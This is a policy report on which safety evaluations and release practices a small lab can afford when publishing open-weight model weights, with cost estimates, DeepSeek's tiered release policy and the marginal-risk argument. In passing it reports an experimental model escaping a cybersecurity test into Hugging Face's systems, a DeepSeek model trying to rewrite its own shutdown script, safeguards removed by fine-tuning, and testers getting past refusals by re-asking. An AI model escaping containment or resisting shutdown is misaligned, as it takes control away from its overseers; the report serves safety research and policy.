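# Safety practices a small lab can afford when it releases a mid-capability open-weight model

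## What changes when a small lab publishes its model weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that hold what the model has learned. A language model converts text into numbers and repeatedly combines them with its weights to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Anyone who has the we
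ights file and a computer that can load it can run the model without further help from the developer. The computer can be modest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a size of 60.8 gibibytes for the larger of the company's two open-weight models, small enough for a single data-centre chip. The smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

Developers set the weights in stages. The first stage, pretraining, is usually the most expensive. The model starts with random weights and predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its predictions slightly. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. The pretrained model can continue a piece of text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

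Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this in two stages. The model first trains on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then produces its own responses, which are scored by a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes how the model responds but does not, by itself, delete the knowledge the model gained in pretraining.

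With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models nobody outside the company can use to models published with all their data and code. Most models that people call "open source" fall in between, with public weights but unpublished training data.

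### What the developer gives up

A company that serves a closed model can run filters around it, typically one that checks each request before it reaches the model and another that checks each answer before it reaches the user. These filters are separate from the weights. A lab can publish them with its model, but anyone who downloads the model can leave them out without any technical skill, so they will not stop someone who wants a forbidden answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still describes them as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products on the model.

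Safeguards trained into the weights stay with the file when it is copied, but refusal training is just fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can remove safeguards or train in harmful abilities, and that even well-intentioned fine-tuning can bring back harmful behaviour. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a developer can at most make safeguards laborious to remove, and the most useful measure of a safeguard is how much work its removal takes.

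The developer also loses the ability to reverse a release. OpenAI needed that ability in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, which it served through ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, watched early use over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was in full circulation for about four days.

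OpenAI's testing had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The harm stopped when it did because OpenAI could see how people were using the model and replace it for everyone at once.

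Neither was possible with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models that OpenAI published for download that August. On the day of the release, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main site that hosts such models, at over 3 million a month. If the model had carried the April fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but every existing copy would have kept working with the fault.

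(It would be too strong to say that a lab can do nothing. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues count that as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated one will find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a safer replacement can hasten a bad model's obsolescence. Presumably both work best in the first days, before copies multiply.)

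A lab that publishes its model weights also cannot monitor how people use the model. It sees only a download count, whereas the provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. This makes it hard to stop misuse or to find out afterwards whether the release did more good or harm. Other people will modify the model, combine it with their own work and republish the result, often in another country. Casper and colleagues note that such long supply chains blur who is accountable when something goes wrong. Companies that build on the model inherit its flaws, and the lab cannot push a fix to them.

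### What open weights make possible

Almost all of those losses are also reasons to want open weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its patients' records from the model's developer, because the developer cannot see how anyone uses the model. A firm that builds a product on downloaded weights knows that nobody can withdraw the model or change its behaviour overnight. Because anyone can modify the weights, people can adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes, to use examples from Bengio and colleagues. They put the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. For most universities and companies, the realistic alternative to someone else's open weights is to rent access on the owner's terms.

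Publishing weights also helps research, because outside scientists can inspect the model, modify it and repeat each other's experiments on the identical version. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is about the risks, credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute likewise says that open weights let more people look for flaws and make the market less concentrated.

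A less obvious benefit of publishing weights is that defenders can use them to investigate attacks. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reported that September, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. It then used a Chinese open-weight model. Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder the people cleaning up after an attack, and defenders who hold the weights don't have to accept the restrictions someone else chose.

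According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The original developers had no way to prevent either.

How to weigh the benefits and risks of a release depends heavily on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues allow that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further in Hall's article. Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious actors, since others already give away comparable ones, and also objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few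 companies. Stoica's first argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. This argument is strongest for models less capable than the best ones already available for download, as most small labs' models are.

### Two kinds of small lab

Some small labs pretrain a model from scratch, and others fine-tune one that someone else has published. This difference determines which safeguards a lab can use.

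The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, pretrains its own models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, which they published along with the training data, the code and snapshots from partway through training. They compare their results with those of other groups that pretrain in the open, including Stanford's Marin project and the makers of Apertus and Gaperon. Pretraining a small enough model can cost far less. *Puro-2B* (2026) documents a model of about 2 billion parameters that a self-described "poor lab" trained on consumer RTX 5090 graphics cards within a budget of $5,090.

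Arcee AI, an American startup, used to only adapt existing models for corporate customers such as SK Telecom, according to Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI released a 400B parameter open source Llama 4 Maverick challenger*. It began to pretrain its own because it wanted to stop depending on other companies' models and because some customers worried about Chinese ones. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* rather dismissively calls the older work "polishing other people's checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers three models, the largest with 400 billion parameters. That one cost about $20 million to train, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, so Arcee is a small lab by its headcount of 30 but well outside that category by its training bill. Other startups have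 stayed with fine-tuning. Nous Research built the larger Hermes 4 models of 2025 on Meta's Llama, and Deep Cogito built its first models, the same year, on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

A lab that pretrains its own model can leave dangerous material out of the training text, but a lab that fine-tunes an existing model cannot. Often it can't find out what the original developer left in, because most publishers of open weights keep their data private. The fine-tuned model inherits any hazardous knowledge and weaknesses the original has, and fine-tuning, even on harmless data, may weaken the refusals that the original developer put in.

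A small lab that fine-tunes a published model has some advantages over one that trains from scratch. It can compare several published models and start from the one with the best safety record. Its training costs much less, so the same safety budget is a larger share of the project's total. The original weights are already public, so its release adds only what the fine-tuning changed. Tuning a model to write better legal summaries may add almost no risk, while tuning one on virology papers could add significant risk.

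### The invented lab and its budget

What a lab can afford depends on its size and budget, so this report uses an invented lab as an example. Its figures are round numbers that resemble those of real projects. The lab has twenty staff and $100,000 to spend on safety. It pretrains a model with 30 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens and intends to publish the weights.

The cost of training the model depends on how many arithmetic operations it takes and how fast the chips perform them. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. For the H100, a widely used AI chip, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications and that ordinary training does not use. Without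 it, NVIDIA (2024) specifies half the listed speed, or about 990 trillion. Real training runs reach only part of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which prices training runs with the same rule of six, takes 40% as typical.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 6 × 30 billion parameters × 6 trillion tokens | about 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
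| Operations per H100 per hour | 990 trillion a second × 40% × 3,600 seconds | about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip time | operations needed ÷ operations per H100 per hour | about 750,000 H100-hours |
| Cost | 750,000 hours × $2.50 | about $1.9 million |

An H100-hour is one hour's use of one H100. The larger Olmo 3 model can serve as a check on the method because it is close to the invented model, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion training tokens. At the 41% utilisation that Ettinger and colleagues report, the rule predicts about 720,000 H100-hours. Their main pretraining phase took 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 H100-hours. That is about a third more than predicted, and it includes restarts after crashes and other engineering trouble. They put the total cost, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, at $2.75 million, based on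 $2 per H100-hour. The $1.9 million estimate therefore covers only pretraining that goes smoothly, and the invented lab should expect to pay more.

The hourly price also changes. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rental price of $2.95 for late November, at which the same run would cost $2.2 million. These price changes don't alter the cost's order of magnitude. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, nearly three times the invented lab's total.

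The safety budget is about 5% of the training bill. At $2.50 an hour, it would buy 40,000 H100-hours if the lab spent it all on chips, leaving nothing for outside testers. The lab can afford several useful practices but not all of them, and a low price doesn't make a practice worth buying. An output filter, for instance, might cost very little, but it protects nobody from a user who declines to run it. It therefore makes sense to judge each practice by whether the lab can afford it and how much protection it still provides once strangers hold the weights.

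## Mid-capability and added risk compared with existing models

How much risk a small lab's release adds depends on what people can already download. A mid-capability model is one that is weaker in every dangerous domain than the strongest open-weight model available when it is released. A dangerous domain is an area of ability that could help someone cause serious harm, such as hacking or biological weapons.

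More exactly, a new model *m* is mid-capability if, in every domain *d*, its test score *s(m, d)* is lower than the highest score *s(r, d)* of any model *r* that people can already download. A model that ties the highest score in any domain doesn't qualify. Different models may hold the top score in different domains, so a lab may need more than one reference model. The definition has no lower limit, so "mid" is a slightly misleading word for "not in the lead". Puro-2B, whose makers had a budget of about $5,000, presumably qualifies too.

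### Compute, benchmark rank and rank in each domain

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest alternative measure. A lab can calculate it before training, and nobody has to write or handle dangerous test questions. Some laws use it to identify large models. The invented lab's model takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Compute is loosely related to ability. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that parameter count, which is closely related to compute, is an imperfect measure of risk, but that much larger models are often more capable. They also note that the term "open-weight model" covers a wide range of sizes. Among the ten most-downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times the size of others.

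Training compute is a flawed measure of capability because it leaves out what the model learned from. A training run on ordinary web pages counts the same as an equally long run on text full of virology. A lab can also train on a stronger model's answers (distillation) and so gain abilities that took another developer's compute to produce. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the leading closed labs sell American open-weight developers the right to distill their models.

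General benchmark rank measures ability directly, usually by averaging scores over many subjects, but an average can hide unusual strength in one of them. For example, a model that scores 40 in nine subjects and 90 in chemistry averages 45. Another model that scores 70 in all ten is 25 points ahead overall but 20 points behind in chemistry, the one subject in which the difference might matter to somebody making a weapon.

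Ranking a model separately in each dangerous domain avoids this but requires more testing, and the result still depends on which tests the lab picks. On short hacking tasks, DeepSeek's open-weight model V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. But on a long simulated attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. A cautious lab should therefore call its model weaker than an existing one only if it scores lower on every serious test in the domain.

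Small differences in score also mean little. If two models each solve half of a set of 70 tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for each score and about 8.5 for the difference between them. The second figure assumes the two results are independent, and giving both models the same tasks usually reduces it. If a lab's model scores five points below the reference model, the lab has not shown that its model is weaker.

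### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek adopted the domain-by-domain approach in a 12-page policy summary that it published on 3 December 2026. The next day the company took the file off its website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies partly on copies other people had saved. The policy covers four domains:

- cyberattacks, meaning large-scale ones
- chemical and biological risk, which includes help with any stage of a weapon from design to use
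- harmful manipulation of large populations, or of people who make important decisions
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. It compares them in each domain and ignores the overall ranking, because a model that trails on average can still lead in one dangerous area (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

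| Tier | Ability in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without outside filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
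| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A mid-capability model is one that is L1 in all four domains. A single L2 grade takes it out of the category.

DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk that it undertakes not to reach. It borrows them from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each of the five red lines specifies the setting in which the model runs, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. For L2 models, DeepSeek also prioritises safety measures that keep working after release, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek therefore can't rely on an output filter for these models.

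Before any open-weight release, including an L1 release, DeepSeek switches off the filters around its hosted service and tests the model again in all four domains. In late November Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those too. OpenAI's gpt-oss study and Thinking Machines' assessment of its Inkling model covered the case where those refusals are removed.

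DeepSeek also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that does deceive them. The distinction seems less useful for open weights than for a hosted service, since fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies. It matters most for loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

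Outsiders would find much of this hard to check. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. However, the people who run the evaluations must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. A lab of twenty could imitate this only roughly, perhaps by giving one person outside the training team the power to delay a launch.

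L1 has a more basic gap because it requires no red-line analysis. If the strongest open-weight model has already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker model might have crossed it too and would still be L1. DeepSeek commits not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. It could then pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). But this safeguard works only if somebody assesses the model's absolute risk after it passes the relative test.

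### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how wide the L2 band is, and how long dangerous abilities stay behind a company's filters before anyone can download them. AISI's July 2026 analysis, the most detailed public measurement of this gap for hacking, found that the best open-weight models matched closed models that were four to seven months old. AISI's earlier internal tests found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

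The 70 short tasks in AISI's analysis cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. They range from tasks for a technically minded novice to tasks for someone with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months.

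AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected network. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

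The gap of four to seven months describes past models and may not hold for future ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute would not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. A later joint test with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests that they did not do so immediately. The test measured how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

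For AI ability in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months, based on other groups' data. Casper and colleagues had cited six to twelve months, and Özcan and colleagues had cited a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. These estimates come from different methods, so the fall may partly reflect what each group measured. AISI's own two hacking figures are better evidence that the gap narrowed.

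A mid-capability model trails closed models by more than the best open-weight model does. If it is six months behind the best open-weight model at hacking, and that model is four to seven months behind closed models, then closed models had its abilities roughly ten to thirteen months ago. Defenders have had that long to prepare, and an equally capable open-weight model has already been available to attackers for six months.

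### The marginal-risk argument

To work out a release's marginal risk, take the harm to expect if the lab publishes the model and subtract the harm to expect if it does not. The argument that a mid-capability model has a low marginal risk runs as follows:

1. People can already download models that are at least as capable in every dangerous domain.
2. Those models are as easy to get, run and misuse as the new one.
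3. So anyone who would misuse the new model could do as much harm without it, and releasing it adds little.

There is good evidence that models better at hacking than the invented lab's are available. Besides Kimi K3, Hedlin's list of capable open-weight models in September 2026 includes GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. It would be very surprising if a general-purpose model that cost about $2 million to train beat all of them at hacking. But AISI warns that its results are not evidence about other abilities, so the lab would have to test its model and a reference model side by side for biology, manipulation and loss of control.

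Running the reference model is cheap compared with finding or writing good tests. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would use at most 875 million tokens. GLM-5.2 costs about $46 per 100 million tokens at the prices AISI used, so a comparison of that size would cost at most about $400.

The existing models' safeguards are hardly an obstacle to misuse, though it is harder to say whether these models are as easy to misuse overall. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any pushback.

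Hardware is more of an obstacle, because some leading open-weight models need specialised machines. The invented lab's model has 30 billion parameters and takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces that to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. People without the hardware for a larger model can rent access to one, but the company that runs it can keep records and close accounts. Someone who wants to avoid that oversight may prefer to run a weaker model at home.

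The lab should therefore also compare its model with the strongest open-weight model that runs on the same hardware. It would probably pass that comparison too. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model of about the same size, on 4 December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

Price also matters, because an attacker can make more attempts with a cheaper model on the same budget. In AISI's simulations, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one GLM-5.2 attempt cost as much as 38 with V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 38 worked would be 1 − 0.95³⁸, or about 86%. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that cannot do a necessary step will fail every time. Still, a fair comparison tests the models at equal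 budgets as well as at equal numbers of attempts.

Even if stronger and equally convenient models exist, the release adds little risk only if the people who would misuse it would otherwise use those models. A determined attacker presumably would, but someone who misuses whatever model is already installed might not.

A release can also reduce risk if users switch to it from less safe models. Hedlin argues that if the United States abandoned open-weight models, riskier Chinese ones would take their place, and that safer American models could displace the Chinese ones. A small lab's release could plausibly reduce accidental harm this way, since ordinary users may well choose the safer model. It is much less likely to reduce deliberate misuse, because an attacker has no reason to give up a stronger model for a weaker, safer one.

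### Where the comparison can mislead

Many releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot. If ten developers each publish a model 5% better than the last at some dangerous task, each can call its contribution small, yet the final model is 63% better than the one they started from. This is a serious objection to L2 releases. It is weaker against mid-capability models, which by definition never raise the top score, but they could still add to the total risk by making dangerous abilities cheaper or more widespread. DeepSeek's risk estimates include a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. This seems the right precaution, although nobody has shown how to measure the cumulative contribution well.

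The reference model may itself be unsafe. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models in ability but far behind them on safety. A new model could therefore be less dangerous than GLM-5.2 and still be unsafe.

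Defenders of the marginal-risk argument can reply that it concerns only the difference one release makes, and that GLM-5.2 stays available even if the lab withholds its own model. I don't object to that reply, but it requires the lab to run its own tests of the reference model, with as much effort as it puts into testing its own. If the lab works hard to bring out the reference model's abilities but tests its own model casually, its own will look safer than it is.

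The baseline also rises with every stronger release. An unchanged model that is L2 in January can become L1 in April because another company has published a better one. The lower rating is justified because the model's marginal risk has fallen. Waiting to release is therefore an unusually cheap safety measure for a small lab. However, a purely relative rule lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If the strongest open-weight model one day gives real help with a pandemic weapon, such a rule would permit any number of slightly weaker ones. A sensible policy also needs some absolute limits, which should apply even to L1 models.

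When a model adds a new kind of input or output, there may be no existing model to compare it with. If a lab adds convincing voice imitation to a mediocre language model, it cannot show that the release adds little risk by pointing to stronger text models. It has to compare the model with the best open voice model, and if there is none, it cannot claim that equivalent tools are already available.

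### Misuse so far

Synthetic child abuse imagery remains the clearest harm from modified open-weight models. Casper and colleagues also cite research that found text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. The thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are weaker evidence, because removing refusals is not harmful in itself, and refusals also hindered Hugging Face's investigators. Özcan and colleagues add that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for military purposes in China, although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use.

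They also acknowledge that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by mid-2025, but caution against taking that as evidence of safety. Their caution seems right for a period in which models were improving quickly, since the older ones may have been too weak to do much damage. But the lack of such misuse is some evidence in favor of publishing another model at the older level.

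### Three hard cases

The definitions disagree most about specialised models.

| Model | Training compute | General benchmark rank | Rank in each dangerous domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented lab's general-purpose model | Moderate | Middling | Mid-capability, if tests confirm it |
| Small biology model | Very low | None, if it cannot answer text questions | Possibly in the lead in biology |
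| Image generator | Often low | None on text benchmarks | Depends on which domains are on the list |
| Small model with unusual hacking skill | Low | Low | Possibly in the lead in hacking |

Training a biology model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of genetic sequence takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about half a percent of the invented lab's total, so a compute threshold low enough to include this model would include almost every other model too. Comparing it with a chatbot wouldn't measure its added risk either, because answering questions about a virus and proposing a new genetic sequence are different tasks. The lab should compare its model with the best downloadable model for the same kind of sequence work. It should also test its model together with a general-purpose model, which might guide a novice through using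 the specialised one. If no comparable model has open weights, the release isn't mid-capability, even if the model is small.

Another weakness, which matters for image generators, is that the result depends on which domains are listed. None of DeepSeek's four covers child sexual abuse material, so a generator could be L1 in all of them and still be well suited to making it. A lab that releases an image model needs to add that domain. Even then, the usual comparison with the strongest existing tool is less reassuring than it is for weapons. With a biological weapon, the main worry is whether the best available tool is good enough for someone to succeed once. Every abuse image does harm, so a second generator that is no better than the first but runs on cheaper hardware can increase the total harm.

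A small model that is unusually good at hacking is the easiest of these to classify. Suppose a lab fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on software vulnerabilities, and the model beats every open-weight model on short tasks but makes no progress in long simulated attacks. The model is L2 for cyberattacks, because a skilled attacker can plan the long attack and use the model for the short tasks. The lab could reduce the model's hacking ability before release, as Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will do with their advanced models. But if the lab built the model for defenders, this would weaken the skills they need to find flaws before attackers do. The lab could instead wait until a stronger open-weight model is available, or give the model to selected defenders first.

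## What safety tests a small lab can afford before release

A lab that says its model is weaker than those already available to download has to support that claim with tests, which vary enormously in cost. Running five hundred multiple-choice questions takes a few minutes on one chip. Testing whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work requires a laboratory, two months and well over a hundred participants.

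### Knowledge, willingness, agents and novices

In a knowledge test, the model is given questions with known answers. In the Virology Capabilities Test, it has to pick out every true statement about a laboratory problem. A program marks the answers, so the test costs little unless the set is huge, as it is with HELM, a suite of 42 scenarios that Stanford researchers released in 2022. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI testing, collected prices in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). HELM took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours per open model, or $1,350 to $10,500 at $2.50 an hour. Most of HELM measures general ability, so a small lab can skip it. A set of 3,000 questions on dangerous subjects, at 5,000 tokens an answer, uses 15 million tokens, which cost about $7 at the price given earlier for GLM-5.2.

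Willingness tests measure how often the model complies with harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts) as the most widely cited sets. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts to catch models that refuse too much. Generating the answers costs a few dollars, but judging them costs more because somebody has to decide whether each answer would help a wrongdoer, or at least check a program's verdicts.

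A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. A single answer differed from the majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three answers reduced that to about 5%.

An agent test gives the model tools, such as a command line or a browser, and lets it work through a task in many steps. Each step calls the model again, so costs rise quickly. In Hugging Face's published price list, one run of an agent benchmark costs between 12 cents and $2,829. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once each. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

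Those totals come mostly from expensive closed models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives median prices for seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks that add up to about $800 per agent. On one coding benchmark, the price per task ranged from 8 cents to $32. A lab that runs its own 30-billion-parameter model should pay close to the bottom of such ranges. Spending more also doesn't reliably raise the score. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 scored 40% and one that cost $171 scored 42%.

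Repeating each test matters because a single run would usually miss an attack that the model completes in 10% of attempts, and an attacker can keep trying.

The most direct test is whether the model helps real people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, so there was no sign of a large benefit. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI raised success about 1.4-fold, but the estimate was also compatible with no effect. The participants' time came to nearly 24,000 hours,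 which would cost about $480,000 at an assumed $20 an hour, excluding the laboratory.

Studies done on a computer are cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices, who spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks and were about four times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone. A small lab could pay 20 people $30 an hour for ten hours each, or $6,000 in total, but it would learn very little from so few people. If five of the ten people with the model succeeded and only one of the ten without it did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 7% of the time, so even a fivefold difference would not settle whether the model helps.

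Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often outscored the novices using them. On questions of this kind, a $7 knowledge test therefore gives a rough idea of the most help a novice would get. The laboratory trial suggests that much of that help disappears when people have to do the physical work. A low score in biology is fairly reassuring if the lab has tested properly. A high score is a good reason to pay for an expert's opinion before release, though it doesn't prove that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

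### Why question sets shrink and agent tests mostly don't

Many test questions are redundant. If nearly every model that gets question 12 right also gets question 480 right, the second answer adds almost no information. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computation needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

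Agent benchmarks start with only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so there is much less to cut. Each task is a long run whose result depends partly on luck and partly on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that every agent solves, or none does, can't separate a better agent from a worse one. If the chance of success is *p*, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at one half. This filter makes the benchmarks 2 to 3.5 times smaller. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since cut one agent benchmark about fivefold, but another only 1.6-fold.

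A lab can also save money by stopping a run once its outcome looks certain. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a program on past runs to decide when to stop, which eliminated 13% to 26% of the steps. Its predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. That accuracy may be enough for a leaderboard, but safety testers care most about unexpected late successes, and such a program is likely to cut those runs short.

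Shrinking a test preserves rankings much better than scores. When Ndzomga tried the reduced benchmarks on unfamiliar scaffolds and newer agents, the rankings stayed close to the full ones (a correlation of at least 0.90), but the predictions of actual scores got much worse. This can make a safety test useless. If three models comply with 0.5%, 2% and 8% of 5,000 harmful prompts, a subset chosen because it separates the models well might show 5%, 20% and 80%, which is the right order but ten times the true rates.

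Some methods correct for this by giving each remaining question a weight. The compressed benchmarks of Huang and colleagues reproduce full scores with an average error of 0.2 to 2 percentage points. That error is small for a model that scores 60%, but if a model fails to refuse 0.5% of the time, an error of 2 points is four times the failure rate the lab wants to measure.

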